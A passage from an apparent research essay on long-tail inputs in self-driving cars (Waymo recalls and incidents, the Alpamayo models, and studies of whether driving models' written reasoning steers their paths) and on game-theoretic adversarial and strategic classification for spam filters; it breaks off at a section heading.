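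The theorem assumes that the learner cannot work out a rare kind's label from the other kinds. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such results carry over to typical datasets. Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts, used in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), helps here. Arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can only be learned by observation, while systematic facts, such as the answer to a sum, follow from rules. Driving involves both. That a kitchen chair in a parking space means "taken" in Pittsburgh is arbitrary, but a driver can infer from general knowledge that a dog straining against nothing visible is probably on a leash.

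*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare examples it has memorized to handle new cases. Skewed data may also encourage in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its input without changing its weights. So long-tailed data does not encourage only memorization, but Feldman's result means that good performance on rare cases is weak evidence of reasoning.

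### The weak-signal objection

Rare cases may have little effect on training, since a model that always fails on a one-in-a-million kind makes only one extra error per million cases. Training follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights improve performance, and estimates it from a sample of cases. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that if only safety-critical events carry useful information, the ordinary cases also add noise to this estimate. They prove that when one case in a million is critical, including the ordinary ones makes the variance of the estimate at least a million times larger, assuming that individual gradients are about as big for ordinary cases as for critical ones.

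The training algorithm also affects how well a model learns rare cases. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) found that plain gradient descent makes less progress on rare classes than Adam, a widely used alternative that adapts its step sizes.

The objection is weaker for an ability that helps with many rare kinds of input at once, as search does in Hubinger's model. How much such an ability helps depends on the combined frequency of the rare cases. In Feldman's example, 17% of the data are one-offs, so a general method could reduce the loss substantially if memorization does not remove it first. In Waymo's logs, the rare events make up 0.03% of miles, so they would have little effect on unweighted training.

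However, operators have good reason to give rare cases more weight in training when errors on them have serious consequences. Waymo's search for rare miles is one way to do this. If a tenth of a training set came from those 0.03% of miles, they would have over 300 times their natural share. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) instead trained a driving model only on the cases with the highest loss in each batch, which made it better at rare events and somewhat worse at common ones. *OpenLongTail* (2026) adds synthetic footage of rare events to real footage. Liu and Feng recommend training on near misses as well as crashes, because a model also has to learn how crashes are avoided.

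The weak signal is therefore a reason to doubt that ordinary training will produce reasoning about rare cases by accident, but it is no reason to doubt that developers will seek it on purpose. Giving rare cases extra weight may not produce that reasoning, because a model that sees the same 2,000 miles hundreds of times could memorize them instead. Developers could check by leaving one category of rare event, such as animals on the road, out of training and testing whether extra weight on the other categories improves performance on the omitted one.

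## Self-driving cars: rare road situations and reasoning models

Driving is the best available test of whether a long tail of rare inputs leads developers to use run-time reasoning. New rare situations keep arising on the road, mistakes in them can kill people, and several companies now build driving models that write out their reasoning before choosing a path.

### Rare events in a large fleet

Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year will meet a hazard that occurs once per million miles about once in 83 years. Waymo's robotaxis drive millions of miles a week, so the fleet should meet one several times a week. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says its cars handle "one in a million events" weekly, though the company doesn't specify whether that means one in a million miles, trips or something else.

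The fleet's injury record is very good. Waymo reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, and a newer company update carried by CleanTechnica reports 270 million driverless miles and nearly 1,000 avoided injuries. These are Waymo's own figures, but the true reduction would be as low as 70% only if Waymo were missing four-fifths of its serious crashes. The evidence on deaths is thinner. Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths and the software stays the same, and Waymo has changed its software many times.

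Injury statistics also leave out most of what has gone wrong recently. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a New York Times report from the summer of 2026 reprinted in The Star, counts three federal recalls since December, including one for driving into flooded roads, compared with three in the previous 22 months. Over roughly the same period, the fleet grew from about 700 cars to nearly 4,000. Six recalls are a crude measure, but recalls per month nearly tripled while the fleet more than quintupled, which fits Waymo's statement that its rate of edge cases is falling. However, people in a city experience the total number of failures, which can rise while the rate per mile falls.

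### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began setting off too early after stopping for school buses. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator.

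The cars already had features to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting behind a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was holding up the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. On 2 December, it decided to issue a formal recall.

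The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November that took place after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and the company declined. A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents behind it happened after November 2025. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) gives the school districts' counts as 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, although schools were closed for part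 of that time.

School buses stop on every school day and the rule for them is short, so this failure hardly belongs to the long tail. The cars failed because a run-time inference about what the bus driver wanted overrode that rule. More run-time inference does not always make a service safer, and here a simpler car that waited for the stop arm to fold would have done better.

The recall is also evidence about Drexler's assumption that engineers promptly correct each new error. Every car had the update eight weeks after the first known case, but the update may not have been enough.

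### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront for the Independence Day fireworks. The Star reports that Waymo's cars blocked intersections among the crowds, and some drivers waited behind them for more than three hours. Several cars ran out of power, and tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic to them. At least two drove over exploding fireworks. In one case, a man ran into the road, put a firework down and lit it in front of a stationary Waymo, which then drove over it with two passengers inside.

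Waymo had prepared for the evening. It had an employee in the city's emergency operations centre, had agreed to limit where people could hail its cars, and had a team that could take manual control of stuck vehicles. Even so, reports of stalled cars began more than two hours before the show.

Koopman told the newspaper that these cars often don't detect that they are in trouble, so they don't request help. Matthew Raifman, who researches autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to the term "edge case" because large crowds gather in big cities on many weekends. The head of NHTSA made the same objection about emergency scenes, after finding a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of police, firefighters and paramedics. Both are right that an event can be routine in a city even if it is rare in a car's training data. Developers can identify many of these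 events by asking city officials, without doing more driving.

The usual mathematics of rare events assumes that each car meets unexpected situations independently of the others. That evening in San Francisco, many cars met the same crowd at once, and each stalled car made the streets harder for the rest to navigate. A power cut in the city the previous December had left nearly 1,600 of the cars stuck for at least two minutes. Drexler's calculation that one car's chance of meeting a new error is about 1/N does not hold when all N cars meet it within the hour.

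Run-time reasoning might well have helped with the firework, because almost anyone can work out why a man would run into the road, light something and run away. It would have helped less with the gridlock, because even a perfect understanding of the situation would not have freed a stuck car. The useful decision there was the earlier one about how many cars to send to the waterfront.

### Waymo's design, by its own account

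What follows is the company's description of its system, and outsiders have little means of checking it.

Waymo started with many specialized models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to recognize when a light turns green. It found these impossible to maintain as a system and has since moved to a few large models that learn from data what matters in a scene. Large "teacher" models train smaller ones that are fast enough to run in the car. The car also carries detailed maps and combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

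For unusual scenes, the system uses a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input. Waymo trained it with Google's Gemini and gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. The model interprets the scene and passes "hints" to the faster models that drive. According to Waymo, vision-language models reason well about scenes, but they are too slow for real-time control and their spatial reasoning is too weak for them to drive by themselves.

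A separate checker, also partly AI, compares each path the driving models propose with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo does not report how often the checker intervenes or how often the hints change what a car does, the two figures needed to judge how much the reasoning matters.

The rest of the work happens off the road. Engineers test the software in simulations where other traffic reacts to the car, including events too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a vehicle cutting across three lanes of a motorway. Another model, the Critic, searches millions of real miles a week, and tens of billions of simulated ones, for bad driving. Waymo then labels those cases, retrains the software and tests it again. The company therefore handles rare situations mostly through the kind of retraining Drexler had in mind, and uses run-time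 reasoning in an advisory role.

Some of Waymo's competitors give reasoning a larger role. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building single networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands, and that the companies describe these systems as capable of humanlike reasoning. Waymo said it had tried the same tools and found the safety protections insufficient.

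### Alpamayo-R1

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model, published by the chipmaker NVIDIA, that produces written reasoning before every path. The model takes in recent images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason then writes a short causal explanation, for example that the car should nudge right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of its lane. It then produces a rough path in the same way that it produces words. A separate decoder turns the rough path into 64 positions, a tenth of a second apart, that a real car could follow.

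Training has three stages. First, people and software label driving clips with explanations that link a specific decision to something visible before it, because earlier datasets were full of vague remarks about being cautious. The model then learns to imitate these explanations and the paths that go with them. Finally, the model tries many outputs, and reinforcement learning strengthens the ones that score well. The score depends on a larger model's rating of the reasoning, on whether the path matches the reasoning, and on the path itself. This stage raised the reasoning score by 45% and the consistency score by 37%.

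Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately on hard cases than a version trained only to produce paths. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. It also drove a real car through city streets, taking 99 milliseconds for each decision (a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in that time). This partly answers Waymo's complaint about speed, at least for a model that writes only a sentence or so.

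NVIDIA has since renamed the model Alpamayo 1 and released two successors, Alpamayo 1.5 and the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super. The three versions scored 0.73, 1.37 and 1.50 respectively in NVIDIA's simulator. On hard cases, their path errors for the best of six attempts were 1.22, 0.916 and 0.911 metres. Version 2 is more than three times the size of version 1.5, but its path error is almost the same.

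NVIDIA (2026) now describes the whole family as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". Developers can use the models to label data, grade other models, or train a compact student model that runs in the car. Ruoss and colleagues similarly used a chess search engine to train a network that plays without searching. If the student leaves out the written reasoning, the car will rely on learned heuristics, and only the teacher will reason through rare situations.

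The network could have improved by 12% without using its explanations on the road, because learning to explain decisions could teach it which parts of a scene matter. To find out whether it uses the explanations when driving, researchers have to interfere with the reasoning and see whether the path changes.

### Does the written reasoning steer the car?

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 examples from real driving logs, each with an explanation by GPT-4.1 of what the human driver did. They trained versions of one vision-language model with different parts of the input or output missing, then scored the paths each version planned over three seconds. The open-loop score compares a planned path with the human driver's. In the closed-loop test, the simulated car follows its planned path, but other traffic doesn't react to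 it.

| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, text about its own motion and route, written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| The same without written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Text about its own motion and route only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Cameras and written reasoning only | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The blind model in the third row did as well as the one that could see and reason. When the researchers replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the open-loop score fell by only 0.2 points. They also mirrored the car's recent movements, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the model still wrote correct reasoning for the original manoeuvre but steered the opposite way. Reinforcement learning that rewarded good paths did not make the steering follow the reasoning.

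These results are striking, but they partly reflect the test. If a blind model scores 92.9, most of the scenes require little more than continuing to drive as before, and a model doesn't need to learn to use its reasoning for that. A fair test of reasoning needs scenes where continuing as before is wrong.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* tests driving models on 1,000 scenes from the KITScenes LongTail dataset, including road closures, accidents and roadworks. The researchers scored each planned path from 0 for a crash to 10 for a path like an expert's, with 4 for a path that is safe but ignores the navigation instruction. Three models without written reasoning scored between 2.7 and 3.5. Four models with it scored between 3.1 and 5.1, led by Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, though one of the four, AutoVLA, scored lower than two of the models without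 it. The reasoning models generally did better on these rare scenes, but their different sizes and training data may also explain the gap.

The researchers then used a small classifier to extract the steering and speed decisions from each model's text and compared them with the model's path. Across ten reasoning models, the text and path disagreed somewhere in 50% to 97% of scenes. Alpamayo 2, the best planner of all, was fully consistent in only 14%. Hiding the text from Alpamayo 2's path decoder, which produces the path, changed the model's score from 5.06 to 5.10. When the researchers made both Alpamayo models write nonsense, the models still produced mostly sensible paths. The decoder can probably get the information it needs from the model's internal record of the images, without using the text.

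A model could also fail to use its reasoning because the reasoning is poor. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested this with 7,285 questions about what affects the car in a scene. At a junction, for example, a green light is the reason the car is moving, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter only after stepping out, and a parked car on the shoulder doesn't matter at all. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, where guessing would get 45.8%, and four did worse than guessing. (An answer that the software couldn't parse counted as wrong, which is one way to score below chance.)

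The best model was Cosmos-Reason 2, the general model on which NVIDIA built Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, almost 34 points lower, so training it to drive seems to have greatly reduced its ability to answer such questions. Other driving models scored as little as 2 points below the general models they came from. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models were rewarded in training. Scores fell most when training rewarded reasoning for leading to the recorded path, and least when it graded answers separately. This explanation is a plausible guess, since it rests on only four matched pairs.

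There was also almost no correlation between a model's answers and the accuracy of its paths (r = −0.1), but 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. The 1,000 test cases in which models had to produce a path under changed conditions, such as a light turning red, are stronger evidence. Alpamayo 1.5's average error was 1.3 metres in the scenes as recorded. It rose to 2.7 metres in the 209 cases about what the car would do next if something changed. In the other 791, about what the car would have done over the previous two seconds, it rose to 1.7 metres, even though those paths were a second shorter. Some other models either hardly changed their paths or swerved wildly.

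*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest and most direct experiment. The researchers edited the reasoning of four models partway through a decision and let each model finish. For example, they might change an instruction to nudge right around a truck to one to nudge left. Because any change of wording might disturb the path, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. They then compared the remaining effect with that of blanking out the cameras.

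Alpamayo 1.5 responded most. Reversing or replacing its decision moved the path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did, or up to 0.64 metres on average. For AutoVLA and a fourth model, ORION, changing the text's meaning had about 3% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about 16%. The output of those two models apparently depended on some text being present, but only slightly on its content.

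Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path went to the side named in its own unedited text. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 cases and Alpamayo 1.5's in 71 of 155, which is no better than chance. AutoVLA's path matches its text even though it hardly responds to edits of that text, probably because both follow from the same images and route instructions. Agreement between reasoning and action is therefore poor evidence that a car acts on its reasoning. Some of Alpamayo 1.5's mismatches may be harmless, since a bend in the road can easily shift the path more than a nudge of a few centimetres within a lane.

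One comparison in this study suggests that the link between the written decision and the car's path can be strengthened. The released version of Alpamayo-R1 was trained without reinforcement learning, while Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with it. Negating the written decision had about 3% of the camera's effect on the path in Alpamayo-R1 and 18% in Alpamayo 1.5.

### Proposed repairs

When a model's reasoning text and its planned path disagree, the simplest fix is to let the text alone control the car. KITScenes tested this by feeding the decisions in each model's reasoning to a basic model of how a car moves, ignoring the path the driving model had produced. Scores improved for eight of the ten models, with the largest gains among the weakest planners. In those eight, the text was usually right when it disagreed with the path.

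But scores fell for Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, the two models that drove best. A few words about steering and speed leave out much of the detail in a good path. Even the human expert's driving, reduced to the same short list of actions, scored only 5.9 out of 10. A developer who wants the car to follow its written reasoning may have to accept worse driving or train the model to write its reasoning in much more detail.

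In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tried to train a driving model so that its stated reasoning matched its driving. They built a critic, named Pinocchio, that checks the model's description against the images, its justification against the description, its manoeuvre against the justification, and its path against both the manoeuvre and the justification. They then rewarded the model for passing these checks as well as for planning accurately. After training on American roads, 61.4% of its decisions on German roads were consistent at every step, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for its path and 57.5% for one graded by a general vision-language model. Its paths were about 4% less accurate than those of the model rewarded only for its path. Google's Gemini both supplied the labels that trained the critic and judged the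 final results, so some of the gain may come from learning what Gemini rates as consistent.

To test rare events, the researchers used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars to 66 scenes. They counted a scene as a success when the model's reasoning and path both responded properly to the hazard and were consistent with each other. Their model succeeded in five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo 1.5 in three (4.6%). This two-scene difference, which they report as a 1.6-fold improvement, could easily be luck. The failure rate of over 90% is the more reliable finding, though none of the models had trained on artificial images.

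Chembu and colleagues recommend rewards that grade causal reasoning directly and designs that feed language into planning instead of running it alongside. Neither would completely settle whether a model's stated reasoning determines its path because, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, a model can pass every consistency check while computing its path some other way.

### What the long tail has produced so far

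Waymo and NVIDIA both give rare situations as their reason for adding language models, which supports the deliberate version of premise 4, in which an operator chooses to put reasoning into a service. But they mostly use the reasoning where it doesn't control the car. Waymo uses it to supply hints to faster models, and NVIDIA now offers it mainly for training other models. In the published models that write an explanation before each path, the explanation has between no measurable effect and about a fifth of the effect of the cameras.

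Alpamayo 2 still scored 5.1 on the KITScenes scenes with its reasoning text hidden, well above the 3.5 of the best model that doesn't reason. Whatever makes it better at rare situations is already in its weights before it starts to write. It could be a larger and better store of heuristics, built from about 115,000 hours of driving video and millions of written explanations. Or the network could be working out each scene internally without using the words, which would be run-time reasoning that is harder to inspect. Experiments that edit the text cannot distinguish between these explanations. That would take the kind of tracing that Lin and colleagues did on Leela's chess network, which these studies did not attempt on a driving model. They also did not test the software in Waymo's cars, which has encountered far more rare situations than any of the models they examined.

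## Adversarial inputs: classification as a game

An adversarial input may look the same as a long-tail one, but its sender has a different purpose. An email full of odd punctuation is a long-tail input if a careless accountant wrote it, and an adversarial one if a spammer wrote it that way to get past a filter.

The sender's purpose matters because it changes how often an input turns up. Suppose a spam filter fails on one kind of message, which makes up about one in 10,000 messages as long as nobody knows about the gap. Once spammers find it, they will send little else, and the filter may miss nearly all spam. An adversary therefore makes a model's weak spots its most frequent inputs, whereas in a long tail they stay rare. A Good–Turing estimate made before the attack becomes useless, because it assumes that the frequencies won't change.

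In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues noted that the usual methods for drifting data do not allow for inputs that change in response to the classifier. They proposed treating classification as a game in which two players each choose a strategy and receive a payoff that depends on both choices.

### Best responses

In Dalvi's game, the spammer gains from each spam message that gets through and loses something with every change made to disguise it, partly because a heavily disguised advertisement sells less. The filter's designer gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, and the loss from blocking a legitimate message is 10 to 1,000 times the loss from missing spam.

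The game starts with a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word and blocks a message if the total is too high. The spammer's best response is to make the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the limit, unless they cost more than delivery is worth. The designer's best response is to work out how likely a spammer would be to send each message x′ after disguising:

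P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over all messages x that the spammer would send as x′.

An innocent-looking message becomes suspicious if it is the cheapest disguise for many likely spam messages.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. When the spam was not disguised, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked nothing legitimate. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the adversary-aware filter missed 164 and the ordinary filter missed 408.

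These results overstate the aware filter's performance, because it was given the spammer's exact costs while the spammer was still trying to beat the old filter. When the researchers let both sides keep responding to each other, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

### How many queries an opponent needs

Dalvi's spammer knows everything about the filter, but the opponent in Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) can only send test messages and see which ones get through. The opponent starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and wants to find, among all the messages that would get through, the one it would most like to send. The filter stays fixed, so the main question is how many tests the opponent needs.

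For a linear filter, which adds up weighted evidence as naive Bayes does, the number of tests the opponent needs grows only polynomially with the number of features. If each feature is either present or absent and all changes count equally, the opponent can always find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Some other rules are much harder to beat. For example, a filter that passes only two messages would be useless for email, but an opponent who knows the one that needs more changes could find the other only by luck or exhaustive search.

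Lowd and Meek simulated such opponents against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of tests ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the opponent's vocabulary. More than half of the successful attempts came within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and 16% to 28% of all attempts never got started. An operator can make testing harder, for example by limiting new accounts, but a spammer with thousands of hijacked computers can still run many tests. It is therefore safer to assume, when designing a filter, that opponents know how it works.

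### The filter as first mover

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made that assumption. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before responding. Here the filter's designer leads. The followers are all the senders of email, whom the model treats as one player. Senders lose when the filter gives their messages high spam scores, and they pay a cost that grows with the square of how much they alter a message. The designer wants few classification errors and a simple filter, and chooses the filter's weights w by looking one move ahead:

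w* = the w that minimizes the designer's loss when senders respond to w as well as they can.

One alternative, planning for the worst case, is too pessimistic because spammers want profit and do not care about harming the filter for its own sake. Another is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. This assumes senders cannot observe the filter before they act. There may also be several equilibria, and if the players aim for different ones, both can do arbitrarily badly.

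These problems are generally hard to solve, but Brückner and Scheffer found manageable cases. If the senders' loss is proportional to the spam score, the solution is a known type of linear classifier that leaves a wider safety margin on the spam side. It accounts for the senders' expected response only through the position of its fixed boundary.

They trained filters on 400 old messages at a time from each of four email collections, then tested them on later mail. Their best version significantly outperformed a standard classifier in 69 of 80 comparisons and lost in six. It beat a filter based on a Nash equilibrium in 16 comparisons and lost in 14. The advantage was small in a collection that covered only three months, and it shrank with more training data in the one collection where they varied the amount. The spam was real mail from senders who had never faced the new filters, so the experiment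 shows that such filters work better on later mail than standard ones, but not how well they work once spammers respond to them.

### Strategic classification and the shifted threshold

People who game a classifier need not be criminals. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use the example of a school that favours children from homes with many books, so parents fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Their players are a Jury, which publishes a rule f, and a Contestant, who has features x and may present different ones, Δ(x), at a cost c. With +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, the payoffs are

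Jury: the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x), where h(x) is the correct label for the original features;

Contestant: f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)), averaged over the population.

Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2, so the Contestant changes features only if that costs less than 2.

The main result is for "separable" costs, where each set of features has a price, as a number of books does, and the Contestant pays only the difference. Everyone who games the rule then chooses the cheapest features that the Jury accepts, so only the price of those features matters. The Jury can therefore replace any rule with a single threshold on price and accept exactly the same people. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that uses labelled examples to find a threshold close to the best one. For general costs, even ones that behave like ordinary distances, they prove that getting very close to the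 best rule is NP-hard.

Suppose a filter gives each message a spam score, and its designer wants to stop spam that scores above 50. A spammer gains 10 from each delivered message and loses 2 for each point they lower its score, so lowering the score is worthwhile only up to 10/2 = 5 points. If the filter blocks scores above 50, spammers will edit messages that score up to 55 and get them through. The designer should therefore block scores above 45. A spammer would then have to lower a score of 52 by seven points, losing 14 to gain 10, and so wouldn't edit the message.

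This harms honest senders whose messages score between 45 and 50. If editing takes them the same effort, someone with a score of 48 must put in 6 units to get through, and someone who has never heard of spam scores loses the message. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) distinguishes two ways to measure this harm. An earlier measure, "social burden", counts the effort a qualified person would need to make, even if they never make it. The paper's own measure counts only the effort people actually make. If an honest sender with a score of 48 is willing to put in no more than 4 units, the message never arrives, but this adds 6 to the social burden and nothing to the paper's measure.

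This harm can outweigh the benefit. Suppose 100 spam messages score between 50 and 55, 20 honest ones score between 45 and 50, and honest senders never edit. Lowering the threshold to 45 stops the 100 spam messages and blocks the 20 honest ones. If blocking an honest message is ten times as bad as letting a spam message through, the lower threshold does twice as much harm as good.

### When a fixed rule is enough

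All the thinking about the spammer in this example happens before release. The deployed filter only compares a number with 45. Adversarial inputs therefore don't always defeat learned heuristics, because a designer who knows an opponent's possible moves and their costs can build the response into a fixed rule. (Dalvi's filter is an in-between case. It works out possible disguises for each message as it arrives, which took under five milliseconds in tests. That is run-time reasoning of a modest kind, but programmers wrote the calculation, so there is no learned objective to go wrong.)

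A fixed rule is enough only if the designer knows which features opponents can change and roughly how hard each change is. The opponents' gain also has to be small enough that the safety margin doesn't catch too many honest users. These conditions have to hold for as long as the rule is in use, and the designer has to be able to find the rule.

Theorists have shown that finding the rule can be difficult. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that the separable costs behind Hardt's threshold implausibly imply that moving between any two sets of features is free in at least one direction. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a very simple class of rules that becomes impossible to learn from examples once people respond to the rules, even when the costs are simple. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats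 the best overall rule as infeasible to compute and also defines a local optimum. But the impossibility and hardness results describe worst cases, and a service with one well-understood score may be far from them.

### Unknown costs

Designers rarely know what a disguise costs. If the spammer in the example pays 1 per point instead of 2, the spammer can afford to lower a score by ten points, and a filter that blocks above 45 will let through spam that started at 55. That error is tolerable, but errors are worse when changes are very cheap. The spammer can afford to lower a score by 50 points at a cost of 0.2 per point, and by 100 points at 0.1. That difference of 0.1 adds 50 points, whereas an error of 0.1 hardly matters when the true cost is 2.

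*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves that any error in the relative costs of changing different features can make a classifier fail badly. For any two different sets of such costs in a broad family, there is some population on which a rule that is perfect under one set does no better than guessing under the other. That population is a worst case, but the paper also covers two groups whose features are normally distributed. If each group's average is two standard deviations from the ideal boundary, the paper's formula gives 97.7% accuracy for a designer who knows the costs and 75% for one whose estimate of how far people will move is off by two standard deviations.

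A designer who overestimates how easily opponents can lower their scores may block honest senders, who also edit their messages to get through. Suppose the designer assumes that lowering a score costs 1 per point and blocks scores above 40, but the true cost is 2. Honest senders who score between 45 and 50 would have found it worthwhile to edit their messages down to 45, but not to 40, so the filter blocks them.

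A better approach is to choose the rule that does best in the worst case over a range of plausible costs. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) proposed this, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld developed algorithms that provably approach the best such rule for a version of the problem. If the cost per point is between 1 and 2.5, senders will move between four and ten points. A filter that blocks above 43 is still a fixed rule, but its effective cutoff is then between 47 and 53, never more than three points from the intended 50.

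Hardt and colleagues' experiment is more encouraging than the worst-case theorem. They used 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from the Brazilian social network Apontador, and simulated spammers whose cost functions differed from those given to their algorithm. The algorithm's rule still beat a standard classifier, even when spammers could change their reviews only slightly. But the researchers invented all the cost functions, so the experiment doesn't measure how wrong a real designer's guesses would be.

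### Games that call for randomness

*Randomization matters* (2020) defines a pure Nash equilibrium as a classifier and an attack that are each the best response to the other. Some games have no such equilibrium, so the attacker can answer any fixed classifier with an attack that makes the designer want a different one.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives a small example. Half of all points are negative and lie at 0. The other half are positive and lie at −1 or +1. One classifier recognizes positives only on the left and another only on the right, so each is wrong a quarter of the time. An attacker who can move every point by one unit makes either classifier wrong every time. If the designer tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker has to guess which way to move the points at 0, and the error rate falls to three-quarters. (The example allows only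 these two classifiers. One that called everything negative would be wrong only half the time, though it would also be useless.)

This kind of randomness doesn't require reasoning. The designer can calculate the probabilities in advance, and the deployed system needs only a random number. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) adds that, in its model, the equilibrium probabilities minimize the largest loss an attacker can cause the defender, even if the attacker behaves irrationally. The designer must still know the payoffs to calculate these probabilities, and the attacker must not see the random number before acting.

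### Learning against an adaptive opponent

A designer who doesn't know the best rule in advance could learn it case by case. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) measures success by "Stackelberg regret", the learner's total loss minus that of the best single rule in hindsight. The comparison accounts for how people would have responded differently to that rule.

Ordinary learning methods can fail badly when people respond strategically. The Halving algorithm keeps a list of candidate rules, decides by majority vote, and deletes the candidates that prove wrong. If one of a million candidates is perfect, the algorithm normally makes at most about 20 mistakes, because each mistake at least halves the list. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that it can make infinitely many mistakes in the strategic setting. For example, three candidate rules might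 each require a different certificate, and qualified applicants might be able to get any one certificate but not two. Each rule, used alone, would accept these applicants. But no certificate satisfies two of the rules, so the majority vote rejects everyone, and no candidate is ever shown to be wrong. The survey also describes a corrected algorithm whose mistakes grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates, multiplied by the largest number of altered inputs that any one person can present.

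*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) considers an adversary who sees the probability that the learner will choose each rule and then picks the next case. The paper gives an algorithm whose regret grows no faster than √(T log |H|) for T cases and |H| candidate rules, the same rate as in ordinary online learning. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 2,600 extra mistakes in a million cases with 1,000 rules, compared with about 67,000 under an earlier bound. In a simpler setting, where one candidate rule is perfect, another of the paper's algorithms occasionally accepts everyone. Nobody then has a reason to disguise themselves, so the learner sees people's true features. With the same numbers, the algorithm would accept everyone about once in 380 cases, which a spam filter could probably tolerate better than a bank could.

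Unlike the designer in the coin-toss example, Hutton's learner does better by announcing which rule it has drawn, because honest applicants can then find out what will get them accepted. The algorithms also receive the correct answer after every case, whereas a spam filter may never receive it. They adapt constantly, but they do so by updating a rule from past cases rather than by reasoning about the current one, so the updating could happen outside the deployed model.

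The guarantee is only relative to the best fixed rule, so it is worth little if every fixed rule is bad. It also assumes that the learner knows which disguises are possible. Hutton and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, without this knowledge, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules instead of its logarithm.

### Moves outside the model

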